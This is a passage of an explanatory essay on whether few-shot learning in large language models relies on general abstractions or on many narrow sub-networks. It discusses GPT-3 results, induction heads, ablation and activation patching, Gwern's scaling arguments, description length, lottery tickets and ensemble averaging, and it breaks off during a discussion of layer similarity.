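# Few-shot learning in large language models: general abstractions or many narrow sub-networks

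## What few-shot learning is and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Few-shot learning is the ability of such a model to perform a task after a handful of worked examples in its input, the prompt. A user who wants English words turned into French can type this:

    sea → mer
    bread → pain
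    dog →

A competent model continues with "chien". The prompt contains no instruction, no mention of French, and no instance of the word "chien", so the two finished lines must change what the model computes on the third. Researchers have long disagreed about how they do this.

### Training and prompting

The word "learning" can mislead here, because the model's main learning happens earlier, in training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers that fix how it turns input into output. Training sets them. The training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and nudges the weights so that the real continuation becomes more probable. Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture notes for mathematicians and physicists, gives the quantity that training reduces,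 the loss. In simplified notation it is an average over the N words of the text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(next word | preceding words)

The loss is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next.

When training ends, the weights stop changing. The translation prompt affects only the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes between input and output. A new conversation starts without them. In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. One way to produce it is few-shot prompting, in which the user supplies a few worked examples and then a new case.

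Some definitions assume more than this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes models as acquiring "novel associations" from their input. That may be right for some prompts, but it describes the one above poorly. The French words for "sea" and "bread" don't reveal the French for "dog", so the pairing of "dog" with "chien" must already be in the weights. At most, the examples determine which of its existing pairings the model uses.

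### What GPT-3 showed

Few-shot prompting became a major research topic with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They tested the models with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

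Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the aggregate as a rigorous measure. The gain also varied widely between tasks, as a few of their results for the full GPT-3 show.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
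|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general-knowledge questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing stray symbols inserted in a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An improvement from zero-shot to few-shot does not by itself show that the model learned a new skill. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, while the same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. Brown and colleagues attribute the benefit to the examples showing that exactly one word should complete the passage, which a model cannot tell without them. They also suggest that the style of the questions or answers in WebQuestions may have been unfamiliar to GPT-3. In both cases, the examples could be showing GPT-3 how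 to format knowledge it already had.

The stray-symbol task is better evidence of learning. GPT-3 could rarely do it from an instruction alone, and strings like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" are probably rare in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues wrote that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", but said they could not confirm that the tasks were missing from the training data.

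*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, says in its limitations section that it is ambiguous whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it reads a prompt or recognises tasks from its training. It places the possibilities on a spectrum. Translation, it says, clearly must be learned in training, while word scrambling and the use of invented words seem the most likely to be learned from the prompt. The ends of this spectrum are *task recognition*, which is using the examples to identify a task already known from training, and *task learning*, which is using them to acquire an input-output rule not known from training. GPT-3 is now a historical model, and its scores set no limit on what current systems can do. Higher scores don't resolve the ambiguity, though, because a bigger model might be learning more in context or might have more tasks to recognise.

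### Inside a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It works on tokens, and for simplicity we treat each word and each arrow in the translation prompt as one token. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of 96 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in a way that most later work has found useful. Each position in the text has a *residual stream*, a running total that starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads the total, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

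final vector = token's vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

At the last arrow, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, and "chien" should come out on top.

*Attention heads* move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The rest of a layer, which does most of the computation, handles each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer. A head assigns a share of attention to each available position, mixes the vectors there in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds it to the residual stream. At the last arrow, one head might bring in information from "dog" and another from "mer" and "pain". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together.

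With that additive design, narrow parts could together produce an answer that looks general. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with a single layer, made only of attention heads, amounts to an "ensemble" of simple statistical rules. One kind of rule raises the score of token C if token A appeared earlier and the current token is B. Suppose one such rule adds 3 points to both "chien" and "perro", the Spanish word, when "dog" appeared earlier and the current token is an arrow. Suppose also that an earlier "mer" and an earlier "pain" each add 1 point to a range of French words, including "chien". Then "chien" scores 5 and "perro" scores 3, so the model translates "dog" correctly even though no part of it represents anything like "translate into French".

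In a model with two or more layers, an attention head can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. The best-known example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head searches for a position whose mark matches the current token. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. An induction head's function is therefore narrow, but it follows a fully general rule and is not memorised.

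Literal copying would do badly on the translation prompt, though, because the current token is an arrow and the earlier arrows were followed by "mer" and "pain", which are French but wrong here. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that large models use a looser version of copying, which matches tokens that have similar internal representations. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that passed the test for literal copying and also did something more abstract. When given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. From this and other evidence, they suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large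 models, but they described their evidence for large models as correlational.

### Testing what a component does

A *sub-network* is a subset of a network's weights or components that computes something usable by itself. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that experiments have shown to carry out a particular computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers who report a circuit usually do not claim to have found the smallest set of components that can carry out the computation.

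The simplest experiment is *ablation*, in which researchers disable a component by replacing its output with zeros or its average value, then see what the model can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse at it. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

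How much induction heads appear to contribute to few-shot learning depends on what one measures. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations on 12 models and also measured accuracy on few-shot tasks in ordinary language. In the models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, provided that another set of heads stayed intact. These other heads carry a compact encoding of the task, called a *function vector*. For few-shot prompting in particular, the 2022 hypothesis looks wrong or at least badly incomplete.

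Ablation can also mislead because some models contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from an ablation can therefore mean that the component is unimportant, or that other parts of the model can do the same thing.

*Activation patching* asks a more precise question. It copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to test what that activity causes. Take the French prompt and a Spanish twin:

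    sea → mar
    bread → pan
    dog →

The researcher runs the French prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Spanish prompt, replacing a chosen head's output at the last arrow with the one saved from the French run. If the answer moves from "perro" towards "chien", that head's output was enough to switch the language. Copying the head's output from the Spanish run into the French one tests whether the head was necessary. The two tests can disagree if the switch needs two heads together, because patching either one alone into the Spanish run has no effect, while replacing either one in the French run is enough to break the French answer.

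Patching can only find what differs between the two prompts. It misses components that identify "dog", or that handle translation into any language, because they do the same thing in both runs. A positive result also holds only for prompts like the ones tested, so a head that switches the language in lists with arrows may do nothing in a full sentence.

### Abstractions and ensembles

In ordinary use, both central terms could describe almost any network, so they need definitions that a model could fail to meet. An *abstraction* is an internal variable or procedure that works across many inputs, wordings or tasks, including ones absent from training. For the translation prompt, the obvious candidate is a variable that stands for "answer in French". A model would lack this abstraction if one set of components produced the French answer for lists with arrows and an unrelated set produced it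 for sentences like "The French for sea is mer", or if the supposed variable worked only for words that usually appear in vocabulary lists.

An *ensemble* is a set of sub-networks whose outputs are combined, either by averaging them or by giving most weight to the ones that fit. Each member must compute something usable by itself, and more than one member must matter. A transformer is therefore not an ensemble merely because its layers add up their outputs. If the model could produce "chien" only through a chain of components, each useless without the others, an ensemble would not have produced that answer.

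Averaging and selecting are quite different ideas, and writers often run them together. An averaging ensemble contains many rough attempts at the same answer:

output = (1/n) × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Each member f is unreliable, but their errors partly cancel, to the extent that they err in different ways. The prompt has no influence on how much each member counts. In a selecting ensemble the members are specialists, and the examples decide which of them the model relies on:

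output = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here each weight w depends on how well that member fits the examples. (Each prompt sets these weights afresh, unlike the model's own weights, which are fixed in training.) Suppose a French specialist gives a probability of 0.5 to each answer in the finished lines of the translation prompt, and a Spanish specialist gives 0.01. If the two start with equal weights and the model updates them by the rules of probability, two examples favour French by 50 × 50, or 2,500 to 1. Task recognition alone would then look like very fast learning.

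*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay on GPT-3, moves from selection to averaging within a few lines. It first describes a large network as holding countless sub-models, "one of which is likely to solve the problem well", and then explains that the overfitted ones "all average out". The essay goes on to argue that abstract sub-models eventually beat memorising ones, so someone who calls a network an "ensemble" could be on either side of the dispute. The two sides disagree about how general the network's working parts are.

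On the abstraction account, training on varied text forces a large model to learn general abstractions, and narrow, memorising sub-networks explain only its early competence. On the ensemble account, few-shot performance still comes from many narrow sub-networks, and the model averages their outputs or selects among them.

Both accounts predict success on a task as common as translating "dog", but they make different predictions for tasks unlike the training data. Suppose the examples are "sea → merr" and "bread → painn", so that the rule is to translate and then double the last letter. A model that has separate procedures for translating and altering spelling, and can feed the result of one into the other, should have a fair chance of reaching "chienn" even if no such list appeared in its training text. An ensemble that selects among whole-task specialists would have no suitable specialist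 to select. Averaging their outputs would not help either, because members that all lack the rule will tend to make the same mistake, probably plain "chien". How far few-shot ability extends beyond familiar tasks therefore depends on which account is closer to the truth, and benchmarks made up of familiar tasks cannot settle that question.

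## The argument that varied text forces models to learn abstractions

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, set out the abstraction account in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he first wrote in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He wanted to explain why a model that had only practised predicting text could also pick up tasks from a few examples. The core of the argument takes up a few paragraphs, and he offers it as a suggestion. It has six steps:

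1. A large network contains a vast number of sub-networks (he calls them sub-models), and at least one of them is likely to solve a given problem well.
2. The network acts as an ensemble of them all. Sub-networks that overfit, meaning that they match the training data but fail on new cases, average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions.
3. Training produces memorising sub-networks first, because they are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent.
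4. On enough varied data, a memorising sub-network must either grow extremely large or predict badly.
5. Sub-networks that compute the answer by a general rule therefore overtake it.
6. The same thing happens with whole tasks. If the text contains a great many tasks that differ slightly from one another, it becomes hard to learn each one separately, and sub-networks that work out the task from its examples predict better.

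The last step would explain few-shot prompting. Gwern suggests that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was too small or too briefly trained to reach that step.

In this argument, abstraction arises from the ensemble of sub-networks. Researchers would therefore confirm part of Gwern's theory if they showed that GPT-3 combines the outputs of thousands of sub-networks. To refute it, they would have to show that the sub-networks responsible for its few-shot learning are still narrow after training on a huge and varied body of text.

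Averaging can favour a general rule even when few sub-networks implement it. Suppose 105 sub-networks are given a three-digit sum that never appeared in training. Five of them can add. The other hundred have each memorised a different set of sums, and pick at random from the 1,999 possible answers. The right answer gets at least five votes and no wrong answer is likely to get more than two, so the ensemble adds correctly.

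But suppose 30 of the hundred share a shortcut, such as adding each column without carrying. They all give the same wrong answer on any sum that needs a carry, and they outvote the five. Sub-networks that learned from the same text by the same method could easily share such shortcuts, and Gwern doesn't explain why they wouldn't.

Gwern expects the pressure towards abstraction to continue because the easy regularities run out. By his rough figures, an untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character of English. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and learning vocabulary reduces it to 3 or 4. At 1 or 2 bits, a model can write a few sentences that sound human, but people need only about 0.7. The remaining errors are rare and individually tiny. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, instead of guessing, would save less than 0.02 bits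 per character. Once a model has learned the common, easy patterns, it can only improve by getting cases like these right, and Gwern thinks many of them require logic, causal reasoning or an understanding of other people.

### When a procedure is cheaper than a table

Gwern's own example is addition. He estimates that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general addition procedure, so memorising is the cheaper option at first. It doesn't stay cheap. A table of all sums of two n-digit numbers has 10^(2n) entries, and each entry must pick out one of 2 × 10^n − 1 possible answers. (This counts numbers with leading zeros, such as 07.)

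| Digits in each number | Entries | Bits per answer | Size of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6 | 76,000 bits |
| 3 | 1 million | 11.0 | 11 million bits |
| 4 | 100 million | 14.3 | 1.4 billion bits |
| 5 | 10 billion | 17.6 | 176 billion bits |

The procedure children learn at school has a fixed size, however long the numbers are. The five-digit table would take up about one bit for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and a six-digit table would be more than a hundred times larger.

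The principle of minimum description length turns this into a criterion. It favours whichever model gives the smallest value of

L(model) + L(data given model)

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the cost of writing down the model. The second is the cost of writing down the data with the model's help: if the model gives the correct answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer that the model is sure of costs nothing, and a blind guess at a three-digit sum costs 11.

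Say the training text contains m different three-digit sums, each of them many times. A table that covers them costs 11m bits and then predicts them perfectly. A procedure costs some fixed number of bits, P, and also predicts them perfectly. The procedure is therefore the better model when

P < 11m

Gwern's "tens of thousands" gives a rough value for P. If the procedure takes as much room as 30,000 three-digit entries, P is about 330,000 bits, and the procedure is smaller than the table once the text contains more than 30,000 different sums, or 3% of the million possible ones. If the text contained only two-digit sums, the table would always be smaller, because all 10,000 entries take just 76,000 bits, however often each sum appeared. The table's size depends on the number of different sums, which is why Gwern's argument depends on varied text as well as a lot of it.

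### More tasks, fewer solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes a related argument that does not depend on counting bits. A representation here is a function that assigns a vector to each input. The paper's *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations will work for all of them, because each new task rules out those that fail at it. The paper argues that the remaining representations also generalise better, and it counts next-word prediction as training on many tasks at once.

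If this is right, models that can do many things should resemble each other. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks in a standard set also had more similar representations. They also found that better language models were more similar to vision models. To measure similarity, they listed an item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and computed the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Between language and vision models, this share rose with ability but reached only 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The choice of measure also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity measures give inconsistent results and that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

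Even if models converge, they may not converge on abstractions. A network with one specialist sub-network for French and another for addition can do both tasks. Adding a third task rules out networks that can't do it, but not a network with a third specialist. Something else has to make separate specialists less likely than a shared solution. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can give the same outputs on the training data and still work differently inside, so they add a *simplicity bias hypothesis* that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and larger networks do so more strongly. I think the argument depends mostly on this second hypothesis, because without it a larger network would just have room for more specialists.

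The kind of tasks added in training also matters. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from a theorem that convergence depends on how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are, and that together they must span the data's underlying structure. On that view, adding a thousand more vocabulary lists might help less than adding a few tasks of a new kind.

### Next-token loss and simple rules

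There is a more exact link between predicting text and finding simple rules. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from a method of compression called prequential coding. A learner reads a sequence one item at a time. Before each item it makes a prediction from the items so far, and it pays for the new item according to how improbable it thought it was:

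code length = Σ −log₂ p(next item | all earlier items)

Suppose every answer in a ten-line prompt is a French word with its last letter doubled, and a learner's loss is 10 bits per answer before it infers the rule and 1 bit per answer afterwards. Its total loss is 37 bits if it infers the rule after three lines, 82 if it needs eight, and 100 if it never does. To keep the total low, the learner has to generalise correctly from very few examples, which means preferring simple rules to complicated ones that also fit the first few lines.

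This total equals the next-token loss summed over the sequence. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training on this loss across many different sequences produces networks that fit simple models to the data in their context. They tested this with small transformers on artificial problems, including linear functions and sums of sine waves. They trained some networks normally and others to reproduce answers already in their context. When the context was short, the normally trained networks predicted new cases better. Given 15 noisy points, they fitted simple curves close to the true one, while the other networks fitted complicated curves to the noise. The difference disappeared with long contexts, as the theory predicts, because a large amount of data eliminates the complicated rules.

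This simplicity is a property of the rule that the network infers from the prompt, which exists only in the activations. The weights can be arbitrarily complicated. A network that has stored ten thousand tasks, and identifies the right one after two lines, also achieves a short code on those tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues recognise that a full accounting must include the length of the learner itself. They rely on the variety of the training sequences to keep it from memorising any single one, but that doesn't stop it from memorising the tasks behind them. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token training naturally leads to in-context learning, and that performance on any task is mathematically tied to the set of tasks in training. In-context learning is therefore weak evidence for abstraction, since both accounts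 predict it.

Elmoznino and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model read a description of the game and a series of guesses at a hidden eight-digit code, each with its score, and had to predict the score of a new guess. It did far worse than a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and worse even than a baseline that ignored the guess and used only how often each score had come up so far. This is a single task, and the test measured the model's immediate prediction, so it has little bearing on systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. But it shows that broad training had not given GPT-4 a general ability to infer simple rules from examples in one step. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a collection of in-context learners that each specialise in one domain, which would be a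 selecting ensemble by design.

### Does training reward short descriptions?

Gwern's argument assumes that a bloated memorising sub-network is penalised for its size. The training loss corresponds to L(data given model) and doesn't include L(model), so any penalty on size must come from somewhere else.

Limited capacity may push a network toward abstraction, since it can't store a lookup table that doesn't fit. But this constraint loosens as networks grow, so it can't explain why larger models would become more abstract. The training method may also favour abstraction. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, and Elmoznino and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find simple solutions even without that penalty. They describe these influences as indirect, though, and say that learning algorithms are rarely designed to minimise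 description length itself.

I think the best reply on Gwern's behalf is that large models see most of their text only once. He estimates that GPT-3 got through only about half of its training data. When almost every passage is new, a memorised sum lowers the loss only if that same sum turns up again, whereas a procedure helps with every sum. Training therefore favours procedures over memorising, even though the loss has no term for size. One can also treat the whole training run as prequential coding, with gradient descent as the learner. The losses during training then add up to a code length for the entire text, which is shorter if the run finds general rules early.

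Gradient descent does not minimise that total, however. At each step it makes whatever small change most reduces the loss on the current batch of text, which can easily lead to a simple partial solution. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table of 100 entries is enough to predict it. The table takes up about 330 bits and saves 3.3 of the 11 bits otherwise needed to encode a three-digit sum. A similar trick gives a rough estimate of the first digit. A network that collects such tricks improves steadily, and each new one reduces how much the true procedure could still improve the predictions. Whether training then finds that procedure is an empirical question that can't be settled by the description-length argument.

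Rare tasks may not come up often enough to make a general solution worth learning. If the solution takes 10,000 bits and saves 10 bits each time the task comes up, the task must come up a thousand times to make up for them. Most of the odd tasks that a user might invent appear far less often than that, if at all. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern writes that there may be too few instances of a rare problem "to do any better than memorize the answer". He adds that very common problems can each have their own algorithm, learned in isolation. A network that sees thousands of pictures of dogs and thousands of cats can learn two separate classifiers without learning what the animals have in common. He expects general methods to be rewarded in the middle of the range, where problems are similar to each other but not too similar. In a later appendix, he says that capabilities such as induction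 heads and reasoning "need to pay their way".

This makes his position more modest than the six steps suggest, since it allows one model to contain general methods for some tasks and narrow ones for others. The abstraction account can still hold for some rare tasks, provided that their components are common and the network can combine them. For example, if the task is to translate a word and double its last letter, the model will already have learned procedures for translation and spelling that are useful in other tasks, so it only has to learn to combine them.

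Gwern writes that he had never found the theoretical case for text prediction convincing, because a model might just absorb more and more facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". He changed his mind in 2020 mainly because GPT-3 worked. But much of its performance was on familiar tasks, and success on those could come from either general abstractions or many narrow sub-networks.

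### Gwern's later revision

Gwern (2021) restated the theory a year later in a newsletter, *May 2021 News*, as part of a speculation about intelligence in both brains and machines that he called the "Master Synthesis". It describes intelligence as the running of many small programs, weighted by their simplicity. In this account, the best way to find these programs is to train a network that is much larger than it needs to be and contains "lottery-ticket" sub-networks, small parts that would train well on their own. The network averages over these sub-networks, and as it improves, general algorithms replace memorisation. The ensemble therefore remains at the end of the process, but its members are more general.

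His view of existing models has since become less favourable. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, says that training takes a network to the nearest solution that works, which usually consists of memorised data and statistical shortcuts. He calls the result an "assemblage of tricks" that is "genuinely effective and intelligent", but says that it does not generalise far beyond its data because it has not learned the true underlying algorithm. In 2020 he expected that, after enough training, the simplest sub-network that predicted the sums would be one that actually did arithmetic. He now says that, for arithmetic, standard language models up to and including GPT-4 have only "a collection of partial heuristics, approximations, and memorized answers".

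He gives up a good deal of his earlier view, but not all of it. He includes the Master Synthesis in the new essay and calls its general picture broadly correct. He still thinks that large networks average over families of sub-networks, that memorisation comes first, and that enough unusual cases will eventually push a model to the right algorithm. But he no longer believes that ordinary training can reach that algorithm with a realistic amount of data. He now thinks that too much memorisation is itself an obstacle to abstraction, whereas the earlier essay treated it as a phase that models would outgrow. His view of the models of 2024 is therefore close to the ensemble account, while the abstraction account describes what he thinks a different kind of training could achieve.

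He proposes training a network of more than ten trillion parameters on a small, varied set of texts. The training would repeatedly raise the size of the weight changes to throw the network out of its memorising solution (hence "catapulting"). He takes encouragement from *grokking*, in which small networks that have memorised their training data generalise much later. The essay doesn't withdraw his claim that models learn how to learn from examples, and he still cites in-context learning as a case where networks need little data.

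The revision may not deserve much weight. Gwern rates the essay's thesis as "unlikely", and he cites only a social media post for the claim that GPT-4 lacks true arithmetic. Wrong answers can also have other causes. In 2020 he blamed some of GPT-3's arithmetic errors on how the model splits numbers into tokens, and noted that adding commas markedly improved its five-digit sums.

He suggests checking this by comparing training methods on only the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, such as those with more digits than a model can normally handle. He says ordinary sums would be useless for this, because a model that had memorised as much as possible might do better on them than one that had mostly learned to add.

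## The argument that many narrow sub-networks do the work

The ensemble account has no founding essay to set beside Gwern's. One of its clearest early statements comes from a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, beneath a post by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). A commenter called janus had tested whether GPT-3 could sort five integers, using three kinds of prompt:

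| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A description of the task in plain English, without examples | 28% |
| Ten worked examples | 50% |
| No examples, in the style of Python code and its documentation | 76% |

The Python prompt contained no information about how to sort, so GPT-3 can't have learned to sort from it. The ability must already have been in the weights, and the other two prompts often failed to bring it out. janus inferred that GPT-3 has no central store of skills available to every prompt and called this "subsystem disunity", but expected it to change as models grew.

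nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 probably has no real sorting procedure. On this view, a model first learns some regularities of text, such as grammar, and uses them to store a vast number of training passages in compressed form. When it reads a prompt, it averages over the stored passages that resemble it, so that their superficial features cancel out and their deeper ones add up. GPT-3 would sort a list by averaging over its memories of programming tutorials that show short lists before and after sorting, with help from basic operations such as comparing small numbers. nostalgebraist took the unreliability as the telltale sign. GPT-3 gets English syntax right almost everywhere, as one would expect from a real abstraction, but it sorts well only when the prompt suits it.

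The evidence is thin. janus tested one model and didn't report the number of trials. janus also suggested that the weaker prompts might reach the same sorting procedure in a corrupted form, which would produce the same three scores. And the model can't be relying on memories of whole lists. There are ten billion possible lists of five numbers from 0 to 99, and a random guess at the order of five different numbers is right one time in 120, so even a score of 28% requires something that works on unfamiliar lists.

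nostalgebraist's theory combines averaging with selection, since the model averages over memories but the prompt determines which ones. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

### Sub-networks that can work alone

Each member of an ensemble must compute something usable by itself. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that much smaller networks inside an image classifier can learn its whole task. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights (called pruning), reset the remaining weights to their random values from before training, and trained again. They repeated this cycle to shrink the sub-network further.

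One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. A sub-network with 21% of those weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6% did about as well as the full network. When they gave the 21% sub-network new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long and ended up half a percentage point less accurate. They called the successful sub-networks "winning tickets", and proposed that any large, randomly initialised network contains one that can match its accuracy in no more training steps.

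This differs from the ensemble account. Frankle and Carbin showed what a sub-network can do when trained alone, not what it does inside the full network. They also needed only one winning ticket per network, whereas an ensemble needs several members that contribute. They conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised sub-network, but they labelled this untested, and their experiments covered only image classifiers on two small data sets. Their winning tickets also generalised better than the full networks, and Frankle and Carbin suggest that large networks may contain simpler representations. This fits Gwern's use of sub-models better than a theory of narrow ones.

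Useful sub-networks can exist even before training. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, proved that a sufficiently large random network contains an approximation of every network of a given smaller size. For target networks with ten layers of 100 neurons each, and under assumptions that stop signals from growing between layers, a random network with about 630 neurons per target weight is 99% likely to contain sub-networks that match every target to within 0.01. The best earlier bound was 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons per weight. The improvement comes from building each target weight out of several random weights of different sizes, much as binary digits add up to a number. Ten binary digits specify a number to within a thousandth, so greater precision requires only a few more neurons.

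The theorem covers bad targets as well as good ones, so if it guarantees a sub-network that adds correctly, it also guarantees one that adds without carrying. A large network therefore contains plenty of both narrow and general sub-networks before training begins. Finding the right one is the difficult part, and the proof assumes a perfect method of pruning. Orseau and colleagues remark that "Pruning is as hard as learning" in an extreme case with only binary weights.

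### What averaging can remove

Suppose n sub-networks each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ² set to 1, it comes to:

| Sub-networks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
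| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of members grows, but the first does not. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million sub-networks are hardly better than a hundred. Averaging also does not remove any bias that all the members share. If every member overestimates by 3, so does the average. The 30 sub-networks that added without carrying had the same problem.

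Averaging of this kind can emerge without anyone designing it. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained very small networks, each with a single hidden layer of N neurons, to compute y = x². They trained 1,000 networks of each width from different random starts. An existing theory predicted that the error of networks with a standard type of neuron would fall as 1/N⁴. It did while N was small, but as N grew the rate slowed to 1/N. With a smoother type of neuron, the error fell as 1/N throughout. The formula above gives the same rate when the errors are independent.

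Liu and Tegmark examined the networks' neurons to find out why. The best two-neuron networks used a mirror-image pair, with one neuron responding to wx + b and the other to −wx + b. Swapping x for −x leaves the pair's output unchanged, as it should for x². They found the same symmetry in a network with 10,000 neurons, and concluded that a wide network contains many of these small solutions, which they also call lottery tickets, and averages them. They then compared each network with the calculated result of combining two networks half as wide. A two-neuron network was far better than two single-neuron networks combined, because only a pair can exploit the symmetry. At 20 and 40 neurons the advantage had almost gone, so extra width was by then mainly adding copies of solutions instead of making better ones possible.

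The paper opens with a note that its theory is "questionable", though its empirical results stand. Liu and Tegmark found that the tickets were highly correlated, so n must count only the independent ones. In some cases the loss stopped falling, as expected when tickets share a bias. The result also supports the ensemble account less than the paper's title suggests. A mirror-image pair approximates the whole curve by exploiting a real property of the function, rather than storing training points, so the members of this ensemble are fairly general.

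### Layers that average their errors

Language models have another place where averaging could happen, which is the stack of layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) put the idea in the title of their paper, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A residual network is one in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. With two layers, the result is

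output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

A signal can go through each layer or skip it, so there are four routes through two layers and 2⁹⁶ through GPT-3's 96 layers. Most routes pass through about half the layers. A very deep network might therefore behave like a huge collection of shallower ones.

If so, a shallow network with many parallel parts should be able to replace a deep one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block misclassified 6.42% of the images, against 6.37% for a 110-layer network with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble behaviour is dynamic and that it makes very deep networks easy to train. However, a shallow network that matches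 a deep one's accuracy might not work in the same way. The routes through a deep network also share layers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

The most direct evidence from language models comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which considers three things that extra layers might do. Each layer could build a higher level of abstraction on the one below. The layers could take small steps along a smooth path, so that more layers follow it more precisely. Or the layers could make similar contributions with different errors that partly cancel.

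They first ran ordinary web text through Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the running total. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similar small amounts. In the model with 410 million parameters, 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. The rest hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. If each layer handled a new level of abstraction, simple tokens should have stopped changing early, and deeper models should have repeated the early stages of shallower ones before adding new ones. Instead, each middle layer turned the total less in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth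 path.

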